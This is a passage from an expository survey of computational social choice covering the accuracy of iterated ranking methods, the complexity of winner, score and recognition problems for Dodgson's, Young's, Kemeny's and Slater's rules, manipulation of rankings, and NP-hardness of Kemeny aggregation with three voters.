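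Boehmer and colleagues also ran simulations to see how often the methods disagree. For each of eleven noise levels, they generated 10,000 elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates, using the Mallows model. In this model, a vote is less likely the more pairs of candidates it orders differently from a central ranking. At noise level 0 every vote equals the central ranking, at 0.5 the average vote disagrees with it on a quarter of the pairs, and at 1 all rankings are equally likely. They measured the distance between two rankings as the share of the 45 pairs that the rankings order differently. They broke ties using a random order that was the same for all methods.

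With plurality, repeated winners came closest to Kemeny's ranking at every noise level, followed by repeated losers and then score order. At noise level 0.5, the average distance for repeated winners was 0.004, or about one pair of candidates ranked in the opposite order in every five or six elections.

Ties explain much of the difference. When voters largely agree, most candidates have no first-place votes, so score order ranks them by random tie-break. Repeated losers also produces ties in more than half of its rounds at noise levels up to 0.3. Repeated winners deletes the leaders first, so their first-place votes pass to the candidates not yet ranked.

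The advantage doesn't carry over to other scoring rules. With Borda, all three methods were about equally close to Kemeny's ranking, and their distance from it rose from 0 to about 0.1 as the noise increased. With veto, repeatedly removing the loser came closest. When Boehmer and colleagues gave one point to each candidate in the top half of a ballot, all three methods came closer to Kemeny than any method did with plurality or veto. Someone choosing a ranking method should therefore consider how points are assigned at least as carefully as the order of removal.

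The methods also differ in which parts of the ranking they are accurate. In elections with noise level 0.8, under both plurality and Borda, repeated losers agreed best with Kemeny's ranking near the top, and repeated winners agreed best near the bottom. Boehmer and colleagues suggest using repeated losers to find the best candidates and repeated winners to avoid the worst.

They repeated the tests with voters and candidates placed at random in a space of up to 20 dimensions, where each voter ranks the nearest candidates first, and found a similar general pattern. The hardest case for plurality was a one-dimensional space, where the repeated-winners method had an average distance of 0.27 from Kemeny's ranking, compared with 0.43 for the other two methods. Two random rankings would have an average distance of 0.5.

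All of these elections are synthetic. Boehmer and colleagues measured how close each method came to Kemeny's ranking, not to the central ranking that generated the votes. I therefore read their results as evidence about which quickly computed method best approximates Kemeny's rule, although they present the results as evidence that repeated winners is best at finding the "true" ranking.

### Which rankings the ties allow

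With a fixed tie-breaking order, all three methods are fast. Boehmer and colleagues prove that when ties can go either way, as in parallel-universes tie-breaking, it is NP-hard to decide whether some ranking puts a given candidate in position k. This holds for repeated winners and repeated losers with plurality, veto and Borda. Finding out who can come first is still easy under repeated winners, because it takes only one round, but under repeated losers it is NP-complete for STV, Coombs's rule and Baldwin's rule.

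The 2009 paper by Conitzer and colleagues stated the result for STV without a proof. Boehmer and colleagues knew of no published proof, so they wrote one. Their proof starts from a list of clauses, each joining at most three conditions with "or", in which every condition ("x is true" or "x is false") appears exactly twice. The election has a candidate for each condition and each clause, plus the favourite d and a rival w.

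Each condition starts with 64 first places, fewer than any other candidate. When "x is true" is eliminated, 60 of its votes pass to "x is false", which then can't be eliminated for many rounds. The other four go to the clauses that contain "x is true", two for each appearance. After one round per variable, exactly one condition of each pair has been eliminated, and the eliminated conditions describe an assignment. At that point d has 100 votes and w has 99. A clause has at least 100 if the assignment satisfies it and 98 if it doesn't. If every clause is satisfied, w is eliminated next, its votes go to d, and d wins. Otherwise an unsatisfied clause is eliminated, its 98 votes go to w, and d can never overtake w. So some way of breaking the ties elects d if and only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

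The problem is manageable when there are few candidates. Each round depends only on which candidates have already been removed, not on the order of their removal, so an algorithm can work through the possible sets of removed candidates. With ten candidates, there are 1,024 such sets, compared with 3,628,800 rankings.

Having few voters makes the problem easier only for some rules. Under STV, candidates whom no voter ranks first are eliminated immediately without changing the other candidates' scores, so at most one candidate per voter remains. Under Baldwin's rule, the problem is NP-complete even with eight voters.

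### Outputs between a winner and a ranking

Many users need more than a winner but less than a full ranking. Lang, Monnot and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Electing and Ranking*, study three such outputs:

- A ranked shortlist puts k candidates in order above all the rest. A party needs one for its list of election candidates, and a recruiting committee needs one to decide whom to interview.
- A dominating subset puts k candidates above the rest without ranking them. This suits the election of a city council with k seats.
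- A two-way split divides the candidates into an upper and a lower group, and the votes determine the sizes. A school could use one to divide students into two classes by ability.

A full ranking is better for a waiting list when nobody knows how many candidates will withdraw. A winner set and a way to break ties are enough to fill a single post that the winner is sure to accept.

A two-way split of the candidates resembles a winner set because the size of each group isn't fixed in advance. But both groups must contain someone, so a split can't represent an outcome where everyone wins or no one does.

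Cutting a full ranking at the right place can give any of these outputs. Lang and colleagues instead choose the output type first, then look for the output of that type that best fits the head-to-head results. They treat an output as a list of claims that one candidate is above another. A ranked shortlist, for example, includes no claims about the order of the candidates left off it. They measure fit in three ways, and each measure gives a pair of familiar rules at the two extremes.

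| How to measure the fit | Output is one winner above the rest | Output is a full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Count the majorities that agree with the output | Copeland | Slater |
| Add up the margins for the claims in the output | Borda | Kemeny |
| Accept results from the largest margin down, if the output type still allows them | maximin | ranked pairs |

Slater's rule returns the rankings that contradict the fewest majorities, and maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad.

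The middle row shows why taking the top of a ranking can give a different winner from choosing a single winner directly. In the earlier nine-voter example about reinforcement, a beats b and c by one vote each, and b beats c by five. Adding up each candidate's margins gives 1 + 1 = 2 for a, −1 + 5 = 4 for b and −1 − 5 = −6 for c, so b is the best single winner. Kemeny's rule instead adds up the margins for each full ranking, and a > b > c has the highest total, 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, which puts a first.

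Under the same measure, the best two-way split puts candidates with above-average Borda scores in the upper group and those with below-average scores in the lower group. Anyone exactly average can go in either. In Profile A, a, b and c score 6, 9 and 6, so b is alone in the upper group. If we count agreeing majorities instead, head-to-head wins replace Borda scores. Candidate b has two wins, c has one and a has none, so c is exactly average, and both {b} and {b, c} are optimal upper groups.

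## Writing "who won?" as a computational problem

The complexity classes introduced earlier contain yes-or-no questions, and "who won?" isn't one. Before proving how hard it is to find the winners, an author has to replace it with a question of the right form. The usual choice is the winner problem. Fix an election system E. The input is an election (C, V) and a candidate p in C, and the question is whether p wins. *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* points out that such a problem is, formally, the set of all inputs with the answer yes. For E, that set is

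{(C, V, p) : p ∈ E(C, V)}.

Under plurality, the set contains Profile A with p = a but not with p = b, and it contains Profile B with p equal to any of the three candidates. Each election system E has its own winner problem because E is not part of the input.

Yes-or-no questions lose nothing here. With m candidates, asking the question once for each candidate gives the whole winner set. An algorithm that solves the winner problem in polynomial time can therefore list all the winners in polynomial time, and the reverse is obvious. None of the m questions depends on the answer to another, so an algorithm with an oracle can ask them all in one batch. (Finding an attack on an election can be harder than knowing that one exists.)

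### Four related questions

Papers on elections also study these variants:

| Problem | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | C, V, p | Is p in W? |
| Unique winner | C, V, p | Is W = {p}? |
| Any winner | C, V | Is W ≠ ∅? |
| Score | C, V, p and a number k | Is p's score at most k? |
| Ranking | C, V, p and q | Does p score at least as well as q? |

If the winner problem is easy, so are the unique-winner and any-winner problems, because answers to the winner problem settle both. For example, p is the only winner if the answer is yes for p and no for everyone else. The converse can fail. Suppose a rule elects two reserved extra candidates whenever they run, along with whoever else has won. Nobody is the only winner in those elections, so the unique-winner problem is trivial for them, even if it is very hard to tell who else won.

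The any-winner problem is nontrivial only if the definition of an election system allows an empty set of winners. For Condorcet voting, the problem is to decide whether a Condorcet winner exists. For plurality, the answer is yes whenever there is at least one candidate.

The score and ranking problems can't be defined from an election system alone, because the winner set doesn't determine the scores. The two published versions of Borda points elect the same candidates, but the answer to "Is p's score at most 6?" can depend on which version is used. A theorem about scores therefore needs a definition of the score.

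### Dodgson's rule

Dodgson's rule shows how much the choice of question matters. A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps needed to make that candidate a Condorcet winner, where each swap exchanges two neighbouring candidates on one ballot. The rule elects the candidates with the lowest score.

In Profile B, every candidate scores 1. Candidate a loses only to c and needs one swap, which turns b > c > a into b > a > c. Likewise, b needs one swap in c > a > b, and c needs one in a > b > c.

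In Profile A, b is the Condorcet winner and scores 0. Candidate a is one vote short against each rival and can gain both votes by moving from last to first on one ballot, so it scores 2. Candidate c also scores 2, because it needs two more votes against b. Since a and c have equal scores, the answer to the ranking problem for them is yes whichever is listed first, although neither wins.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that the winner and ranking problems are NP-hard and that the score problem is NP-complete. They didn't know whether the winner and ranking problems were in NP. In *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved that both are complete for Θ₂ᵖ.

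### Why the score is hard to compute

The score problem is in NP because anyone can quickly check a proposed list of at most k swaps. Finding a shortest list is hard because a swap that helps against one rival may be needed elsewhere. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove this hardness by reducing three-dimensional matching to the score problem. The input to three-dimensional matching is a list of triples, each with one element from each of three groups of q elements. The question is whether some q of the triples contain every element exactly once.

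The election has one candidate for each of the 3q elements, a candidate c whose score is in question, and two blockers. For each triple, one voter ranks the elements outside the triple first, then one blocker, then the triple's three elements, then c, and then the other blocker. The blockers swap places from one voter to the next. Another group of voters, one fewer than the number of triples, ranks c first. Candidate c therefore has a majority against both blockers but is one vote short of a majority against each element.

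Since a swap gains at most one vote against one rival, c's score is at least 3q. To reach exactly 3q, c can't swap past a blocker, so it can rise at most three places on any triple's ballot. The element from the third group is always the furthest of the three from c, so passing each of the q elements in that group takes three swaps, which uses up all 3q. The q ballots must then belong to triples that together contain every element exactly once. If no such triples exist, moving c to the top of one triple's ballot takes it past every element and one blocker, so the score is 3q + 1.

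Bartholdi and colleagues also showed by reduction that the problem is hard, but their reduction did not limit the score to two neighbouring values, a limit that the proof for the winner problem needs.

### Why the winner problem is in Θ₂ᵖ

If there is at least one voter, moving a candidate to the top of every ballot makes that candidate a Condorcet winner. With n voters and m candidates, this takes at most n(m − 1) swaps, so for 100 voters and 10 candidates every score is between 0 and 900.

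An algorithm with an NP oracle can query, for each of the ten candidates and each k from 0 to 899, whether the candidate's score is at most k. It can submit all 9,000 queries at once. A candidate's score is the smallest k for which the answer is yes, or 900 if every answer is no. Comparing the scores then solves the winner, unique-winner and ranking problems.

### Why a win has no obvious short proof

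Suppose p wins with a score of 12. A list of 12 swaps that make p a Condorcet winner proves that p's score is at most 12. Proving that p won also requires showing that no rival can become a Condorcet winner with 11 swaps or fewer, and no list of swaps can show this. Proving that p lost is difficult for the same reason, since a list of swaps can easily show that a rival needs at most 11, but not that p needs at least 12.

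This doesn't rule out a cleverer kind of proof, but the completeness theorem makes one very unlikely. If Dodgson's winner problem were in NP, so would be all of Θ₂ᵖ and the whole polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes that starts with NP and NPᴺᴾ. Theorists strongly expect that this is false, so calling the winner problem "NP-complete" is almost certainly wrong. "NP-hard" is correct but weaker than what is known, and "NP-complete" is correct for the score problem.

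### The lower bound, through Wagner's lemma

To prove that the winner problem is Θ₂ᵖ-hard, Hemaspaandra and colleagues use a lemma that Klaus Wagner published in 1987. The lemma concerns an NP-complete problem A and lists of an even number of inputs to A, in which every input with the answer yes comes before every input with the answer no. If a polynomial-time function turns any such list into one input to a problem B, and the answer for that input is yes exactly when an odd number of inputs in the list have the answer yes, then B is Θ₂ᵖ-hard.

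In the earlier example of mutual friends, the answer is yes for every size up to that of the largest group, so the number of yes answers is odd exactly when the largest group's size is odd.

For Dodgson's rule, A is three-dimensional matching, and the construction has four steps.

1. Turn each input into an election by the reduction above. The special candidate's score is then a known number K if the answer is yes, and K + 1 if it is no.
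2. Combine the elections in positions 1, 3, 5 and so on into one election, in which candidate c's score is the sum of the separate scores. Do the same for positions 2, 4, 6 and so on, with candidate d. Long blocks of filler candidates prevent c and d from gaining votes cheaply on ballots that belong to a different part of the sum.
3. Compare the sums. If the answers are yes, yes, yes, no, the first sum has no extra point and the second has one. If they are yes, yes, no, no, each has one. In general the second sum has one more extra point than the first when the number of yes answers is odd, and otherwise the two have equally many. The numbers K differ from election to election, so the construction cancels them by adding elections with a single voter, in which a candidate placed j positions below the top scores exactly j. After this adjustment, c's score is at most d's if and only if the number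 of yes answers is odd.
4. Merge the two elections into one, in such a way that the scores of c and d each rise by exactly 1 and every other candidate scores worse than c.

In the merged election, c wins if and only if c's score is at most d's, so both the ranking problem and the winner problem are Θ₂ᵖ-hard. Faliszewski and colleagues give a small example of the last step, in which candidates with scores of 1 and 2 in separate elections get scores of 2 and 3 in a merged election with eight voters.

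The merged election also settles the complexity of the unique-winner problem. If c does not win, d wins alone, so "Is d the only winner?" always has the opposite answer to "Is c a winner?" An algorithm with an oracle can reverse its final answer, so reversing the answers to a Θ₂ᵖ-complete problem gives another Θ₂ᵖ-complete problem. *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2008) uses this argument to prove the unique-winner problem Θ₂ᵖ-complete for Dodgson's rule, and also proves it Θ₂ᵖ-complete for Young's and Kemeny's rules.

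### Young's rule

H. Peyton Young proposed in 1977 to remove voters instead of swapping candidates. A candidate's Young score is the size of the largest group of voters among whom the candidate is a Condorcet winner, and the candidates with the highest score win. In Profile B, each candidate is a Condorcet winner only among the one voter who ranks that candidate first, so all three score 1 and win.

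The complexity follows the same pattern as for Dodgson's rule. The score problem, now "Is p's score at least k?", is NP-complete. *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* (Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel, 2001) proved that the winner and ranking problems are Θ₂ᵖ-complete. The upper bound takes even fewer questions than for Dodgson's rule, because no score exceeds the number of voters.

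For the lower bound, Rothe and colleagues start from the question of whether one collection of sets contains at least as many pairwise disjoint sets as another. If the largest numbers of such sets are x and y, their election gives two candidates the scores 2x + 1 and 2y + 1. This proves that the ranking problem is hard. For the winner problem, every other candidate must also have a low score, so they replace each one with as many clones as there are voters and rotate the order of the clones from one ballot to the next, as in Profile B. Each clone is then behind one particular clone on all ballots but one, so its score is at most 1.

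A small change to the definitions of Dodgson's and Young's rules makes their winners easy to compute. Neither rule is homogeneous, meaning that replacing every voter with the same number of copies can change the result. Peter Fishburn proposed homogeneous versions, which replace each voter with q copies, divide each score by q, and take the limit as q goes to infinity. Young proved that linear programming finds the winners of the modified version of his rule in polynomial time, and Rothe and colleagues proved the same for Dodgson's.

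### Scores can be harder than winners

A rule can have a hard score problem without having a hard winner problem. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2018) shows this for a common variant of Young's rule, applied to approval ballots. In this variant, the candidate only has to beat or tie each rival among the remaining voters.

On approval ballots, x beats y head to head exactly when more voters approve of x than of y. Majority cycles are therefore impossible, and a candidate with the most approvals beats or ties every other candidate with no voters removed. Young's rule therefore elects the same candidates as approval voting, and counting approvals is enough to find them.

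Scoring a losing candidate is still hard. Any network of people can be turned into an election with one candidate for each friendship, plus a candidate p. Each person approves of their own friendships, and one extra voter approves only of p. For p to beat or tie every friendship, no two of the remaining voters can be friends, because both would approve of their friendship and only one voter approves of p. So p's score is one more than the size of the largest group in which no two people are friends, and finding that size is NP-hard.

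On these ballots, the winner problem is in P, the score problem is NP-complete and the ranking problem is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. If the candidate must beat every rival, rather than beat or tie them, the winner problem is also Θ₂ᵖ-complete, so winners are no longer easy to find. With strict rankings, this change does not affect the complexity class.

### A winner problem beyond Θ₂ᵖ

Asking for all plausible scores works only for rules that have scores of this kind. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit's Simple Stable Voting instead defines the winner through smaller elections. It goes through the ordered pairs of candidates (x, y) from the largest head-to-head margin of x over y to the smallest, and elects x from the first pair in which x would win if y were removed. Finding the winner among ten candidates may therefore require finding the winners among nine, then eight, and so on.

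*Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou, 2026) proves that the winner problem for this rule is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all the classes discussed so far. The winner problem is also PSPACE-complete for Stable Voting, a closely related rule that a public website uses for polls every day. In practice, exact computation is feasible only up to about 25 to 30 candidates.

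### What to check about the input

The complexity of a given question about a given rule can depend on how C and V are written, so the following details are worth checking in any theorem about a winner problem.

1. Are the votes listed or counted? Most papers list one ballot per voter. A shorter format gives each distinct ballot once, with a count, so a million copies of a > b > c take one line. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016), in *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*, found no natural election problem that leaves P because of this change. But it breaks the upper bound for Dodgson's and Young's rules, because the number of plausible scores can now be exponential in the length of the input, too many for one batch. Repeated halving still finds each score, but every question then depends on the previous answer, which places the winner problems in Pᴺᴾ. Their exact complexity was left open.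 Kemeny's winner problem does become harder, rising from Θ₂ᵖ-complete to complete for Pᴺᴾ.

2. Do voters have weights, and what does a weight mean? Suppose a voter of weight 4 has b > a and a voter of weight 1 has a > b. The Dodgson score of a is 1 if each swap counts once, 4 if a swap counts by the voter's weight, and 2 if the heavy voter stands for four separate people. Under the first definition, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show that the winner problems for Dodgson and Young remain Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Under the second they are in Pᴺᴾ, and probably complete for it. Reading weights as copies can even move an easy problem out of P. *The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections* (2019) constructs a rule whose ordinary winner problem is in P, but whose version with copies is complete for E, the class of problems solvable in time 2 to the power of a constant times n. Theorists have proved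 that E contains problems outside P, so this jump doesn't depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

3. Does the input contain ballots or only head-to-head margins? Dickey and colleagues use margins, which is harmless because Stable Voting needs nothing else and an algorithm can convert between margins and suitable ballots in polynomial time. Margins would not be enough for Dodgson's rule, where the cost of gaining a vote depends on how far apart two candidates are on a ballot.

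4. Can the rule use candidates' names or the order of the ballots? Consider a rule that elects everyone if all names have the same length and nobody otherwise. Hemaspaandra and colleagues note that this rule is neutral, because exchanging the names of Bob and Joy changes nothing. Yet renaming Bob "Bobby" turns two winners into none. They call a rule candidate-anonymous if replacing names with entirely new ones never matters, which is a stronger condition than neutrality. A list of ballots also has an order, which a proof could exploit to carry hidden information. *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* calls that "cheating".

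5. Does the input give C separately? If there are no votes, nobody can read the candidates' names off the ballots, and a rule that elects everyone wouldn't know whom to elect. Elections without voters also affect Dodgson's rule. With two or more candidates and no ballots to change, nobody can become a Condorcet winner, so the winner set is empty. If only one candidate runs, that candidate wins even without voters. Apart from these cases and elections without candidates, Dodgson's rule always elects someone.

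6. Is the number of candidates or voters fixed? Bartholdi and colleagues gave polynomial-time algorithms for Dodgson's rule for any fixed number of either. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, which lets both numbers grow. Nor does it make large elections manageable, because with k candidates the exponent in the running time is itself exponential in k. For other rules, fixing the number of voters may not help at all. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) proves that Slater's winner problem is Θ₂ᵖ-complete even with seven voters.

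## How hard it is to find a winner compared with a full ranking

Under Kemeny's rule, finding a winner is no easier than finding the full ranking, even though a single name is a much smaller output. Checking that a candidate has won is probably harder than checking that a full ranking is correct.

### Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule

The Kendall tau distance d(r, s) between two strict rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they put in opposite orders. It equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that turns one ranking into the other. For votes v₁, …, vₙ, the total distance of a ranking r is

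K(r) = d(v₁, r) + d(v₂, r) + … + d(vₙ, r).

Kemeny's rule returns every ranking with the smallest total, and a candidate wins if at least one of these rankings puts that candidate first.

In Profile B, the best total is 4, and only the submitted rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b reach it, so a, b and c all win.

The total can also be computed from head-to-head results. For each pair of candidates, any ranking disagrees with at least the minority of voters. If it goes against the majority, it disagrees with the majority instead, which adds the margin. So

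K(r) = (sum of all the minorities) + (sum of the margins that r overrules).

In Profile B the three minorities add up to 3. The majorities form a cycle, so every ranking overrules at least one of them, and each one overruled adds 1 to that total. Finding a best ranking therefore means finding a set of majorities to overrule that adds the least to the total and leaves no cycle among the rest. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem.

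Slater's rule counts the majorities that a ranking overrules and ignores their margins. It agrees with Kemeny's rule whenever all the margins are equal, as in Profile B. The two can disagree if we double the first two ballots, giving two votes for a > b > c, two for b > c > a and one for c > a > b. The majorities still form the same cycle, but b now beats c by 3, while the other two margins are 1. Slater's rule returns the same three rankings. Kemeny's rule drops c > a > b because it overrules the majority with the largest margin, so c no longer wins.

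### Finding one winner and finding one ranking

The top candidate of a best ranking is a winner, so anyone who can find a best ranking can find a winner. Anyone who can find one winner in any election can also build a best ranking by putting that winner first, deleting them from every vote, finding a winner among the rest, and continuing until the ranking is complete. With m candidates this takes at most m rounds. The method works because once candidate x is in first place, the pairs that include x add a fixed amount to the ranking's score, and the order of the others affects only the pairs among themselves. In Profile B, if the first winner is a, then b comes second because b beats c by 2 to 1, and the result is a > b > c.

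So finding one winner takes as long as finding one best ranking, up to a factor of m. But one best ranking may not give us the whole winner set. If a > b > c is a best ranking, we know that a wins, but not whether b does. To find out, we have to check whether some ranking with b first also has a total of 4. A list of all the best rankings would answer the question, but it can contain m! entries.

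### Seven questions and their classes

Researchers study seven yes-or-no questions about Kemeny's rule. In the table, "best" means having the smallest total distance.

| Problem | Question | Answer for Profile B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Does some ranking have a total of at most k? | yes for k = 4, no for k = 3 | NP-complete |
| Winner | Does some best ranking put p first? | yes for all three candidates | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
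| Unique winner | Does every best ranking put p first? | no for all three | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Possible precedence | Does some best ranking put p above q? | yes for every p and q | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Necessary precedence | Does every best ranking put p above q? | no for every p and q | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Recognition | Is r a best ranking? | yes for the three submitted rankings | coNP-complete |
| Unique recognition | Is r the only best ranking? | no for every r | coNP-complete |

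Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved the score problem NP-complete in 1989, in the same paper as their result on Dodgson's rule. *The complexity of Kemeny elections* (Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel, 2005) proved the winner problem Θ₂ᵖ-complete, and the 2008 paper on hybrid elections proved the same for the unique-winner problem. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2021) proved the recognition result. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proved the results for precedence and unique recognition, which hold even with three voters.

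The score problem is in NP because a ranking with a small enough total distance proves that the answer is yes, and we can check that total quickly by adding up the ranking's distances.

For the winner problem, an algorithm with an NP oracle can ask two questions for each possible total k: "Is there a ranking with a total of at most k?" and "Is there one that also puts p first?" If the smallest k that gets a yes is the same for both questions, p wins. With 100 voters and 10 candidates, every total is between 0 and 4,500, so 9,002 questions in one batch are enough. The other three Θ₂ᵖ problems need only a different second question. For possible precedence, the second question is "Is there one that also puts p above q?"

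A ranking r fails the recognition test exactly when some other ranking has a smaller total. Any such ranking proves the failure, so recognition is in coNP. As under Dodgson's rule, neither a win nor a loss for p has an obvious short proof. Proving a win requires showing that no ranking has a smaller total than some ranking with p first. Proving a loss requires showing that every ranking with p first has a larger total than the best ranking.

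If the winner problem were in coNP, all of Θ₂ᵖ would be too, and NP would equal coNP. Verifying a winner is therefore probably harder than verifying a complete ranking, even though the ranking contains more information. The extra information helps because it gives the total that any better ranking would have to beat.

### Checking a published ranking

Checking a Kemeny ranking that an organisation has published means solving the recognition problem. Olivier Hudry observed in 2013 that the problem is in coNP and conjectured that it is coNP-complete. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved the conjecture.

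The paper first gives a short argument that recognizing a best ranking is probably outside NP. Suppose that every best ranking had a short proof that it was best. Then we could prove that no ranking has a total of k or less by presenting a best ranking, its total, and the proof. But deciding whether this is true of all rankings is coNP-complete, so NP would equal coNP. This doesn't show that recognition is coNP-complete, because if NP and coNP differ, some problems in coNP are outside NP without being complete.

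The completeness proof is a two-step reduction from another recognition problem. In that problem, we are given a network of friends and a set X of people, and must decide whether X is a smallest set that contains at least one person from every pair of friends.

1. Replace each person v with two points, v and v′, joined by an arrow v → v′. For each friendship between v and w, add the arrows v′ → w and w′ → v. This creates the loop v → v′ → w → w′ → v. Removing the arrow v → v′ breaks the loops for all of v's friendships, just as adding v to X covers all of them. So X is a smallest covering set exactly when its arrows form a smallest set that breaks every loop.
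2. Replace each arrow x → y with two voters. One ranks x first, y second and everyone else below them in alphabetical order. The other ranks everyone else first, in reverse alphabetical order, then x, then y. These voters agree only that x is above y, so together they give x a margin of 2 over y and cancel out on every other pair.

A ranking that overrules only the arrows that correspond to X is then a best ranking if and only if X is a smallest covering set.

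An ordinary NP-completeness proof for the score problem does not necessarily yield this result, because it only has to preserve the answer to a yes-or-no question. A recognition proof must also turn the particular solution X into a particular ranking. Since every nonzero margin in this election is 2, the same proof shows that recognition is coNP-complete for Slater's rule. However, the elections in the proof contain tied pairs, which some definitions of Slater's rule don't allow. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra needed a separate and more difficult proof for elections without tied pairs.

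### Manipulators who want a particular ranking

Suppose a group of voters wants the ranking X to be among the best. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show that under Kemeny's rule these voters can't do better than to vote X.

The proof works one ballot at a time. If a manipulator replaces the ballot v with X, the total distance of X falls by d(v, X), and that of any rival ranking Y falls by d(v, Y) − d(X, Y). By the triangle inequality, the fall for Y is at most d(v, X), so if X was among the best rankings before the change, it still is.

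The manipulators therefore know how to vote, but they may not be able to find out whether their votes will succeed. That question is coNP-complete for any number of manipulators, including zero, when it is the recognition problem. So a theorem that a manipulation problem is hard doesn't always mean that manipulators will struggle to choose their ballots.

Whether this strategy works depends on the voting rule. Suppose candidates are ranked by Borda points, with two votes for a > b > c > d, two for b > a > c > d and one for b > c > a > d. The points are 11 for a, 13 for b, 6 for c and 0 for d. If a sixth voter wants the ranking a > b > c > d and votes that way, a has 14 points and b has 15, so b stays first. If the voter submits a > c > d > b instead, the totals for a, b, c and d are 14, 13, 8 and 1, which gives the desired ranking. Deciding whether a group of manipulators can reach a given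 Borda ranking is NP-complete. The proof uses elections in which the desired ranking has all candidates but one tied at the top, so it doesn't show that a ranking without ties is equally hard to reach.

The strategy also depends on the kind of attack. Suppose three people vote a > b > c, one votes a > c > b and one votes c > b > a, and an organiser who can delete one voter wants a > c > b. The organiser can get this result by deleting one of the a > b > c voters, which leaves b and c tied at 2 to 2 and makes a > c > b one of the best rankings. Deleting the c > b > a voter fails, even though that ballot is furthest from a > c > b, because only two voters rank c above b and losing one of them lets b beat c by 3 to 1.

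Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra prove a much stronger hardness result for an organiser who deletes candidates. The problem is to decide, given a ranking X of all the candidates, whether deleting at most k of them can make the rest of X a best ranking. This problem is complete for NPᴺᴾ, usually written Σ₂ᵖ. They concede that it isn't the most natural problem, but conjecture that the more natural versions, such as deleting voters, are equally hard.

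Manipulators may also want a candidate p to win and not care about the rest of the ranking. They can still all cast the same ballot, because if any set of their ballots makes p a winner, some best ranking X has p first, and X remains a best ranking when they all vote X. But X is hard to find. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that deciding whether p can win is NPᴺᴾ-complete, but they could prove this only for a version of Slater's rule in which candidates have weights and mistakes about heavier candidates count for more.

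The election in that proof has one tie for each of several true-or-false variables, and the manipulator's ballot sets each variable by breaking its tie. Every other head-to-head contest has a margin of 2, so a single manipulator can't overturn it. Candidate p then wins if and only if no values of the remaining variables make a certain formula true. Asking whether one choice can rule out every later choice is the typical form of an NPᴺᴾ-complete problem. The method doesn't work for Kemeny's rule, because there a single ballot changes every margin, not just the ties.

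### Three voters

The hardness results above place no limit on the number of voters, but a user may have only a few votes to combine. For example, someone merging the results of three search engines has three votes and perhaps thousands of candidates.

With one voter, the only best ranking is that voter's ballot. With two voters, any ranking disagrees with exactly one of them on each pair they order differently, so the best rankings are those that keep the order of every pair on which the voters agree. Both ballots are among these rankings.

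Researchers had known since 2001 that the score problem is NP-complete for every fixed even number of voters from four upwards, but the case of three voters remained open for 25 years. In 2019, *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* showed that the problem is also NP-complete for seven voters. The result extends to every larger odd number, because adding two voters with exactly opposite ballots doesn't change any margin, so only three and five remained open. In July 2026, Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, and Madarasi independently proved that the problem is NP-complete for three voters, which also settles the case of five.

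Reductions are harder to design for an odd number of voters because no two candidates can tie. With an even number, a reduction can use ties for pairs that should have no effect, but with an odd number it has to account for a majority in every pair. Three voters also can't produce some of the majority patterns used in the older proofs.

Peters's reduction starts from max cut, the NP-complete problem of dividing a graph's vertices into a left and a right group so that at least k edges run between the groups.

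1. Each vertex becomes six blocks of candidates, A to F, and each block contains a very large number M of candidates. Earlier blocks beat later ones, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Every order of the six blocks overrules at least three of these results, and only two orders overrule exactly three: ABCDEF and DAEBFC. The first stands for a vertex on the left and the second for a vertex on the right. Overruling one more result would cost an extra M², too much for any ranking within the target total.
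2. Each edge becomes two single candidates, ℓ and r. Their results against the blocks ensure that ℓ costs M less if at least one end of the edge is on the left, and r costs M less if at least one end is on the right. The edge gets both savings only when its ends are on different sides.
3. Each additional edge between the groups therefore lowers the smallest possible cost by M. Results between two edge candidates matter too little to offset this. So there is a ranking within the target total if and only if some division has at least k edges between the groups.
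4. Three ballots produce all of these majorities. For each vertex, they put the blocks in the orders AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF. For example, the second and third ballots put D above A, so D beats A by 2 to 1.

The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction. Peters simplified it and then formalized it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Madarasi also uses max cut and six blocks for each vertex, but classifies the other questions about Kemeny's rule too. With three voters, the winner, unique-winner and precedence problems are still Θ₂ᵖ-complete, and the two recognition problems are still coNP-complete. Peters had thought it likely that the winner problem is Θ₂ᵖ-complete for three voters but had not proved it. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* had proved completeness for seven voters, the smallest odd number until then.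 In Madarasi's elections, the voters split 2 to 1 on every pair of candidates, so the margins are equal and all of these results also hold for Slater's rule.

The reduction also applies directly to finding a ranking, since anyone with a best ranking for Madarasi's three ballots can convert it into a maximum cut in polynomial time. Madarasi further proves that a fairer-sounding rule, which minimises the distance to the most dissatisfied voter instead of the total distance, is hard with only three voters, even when their ballots are all equally far apart.

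### How large the majorities must be

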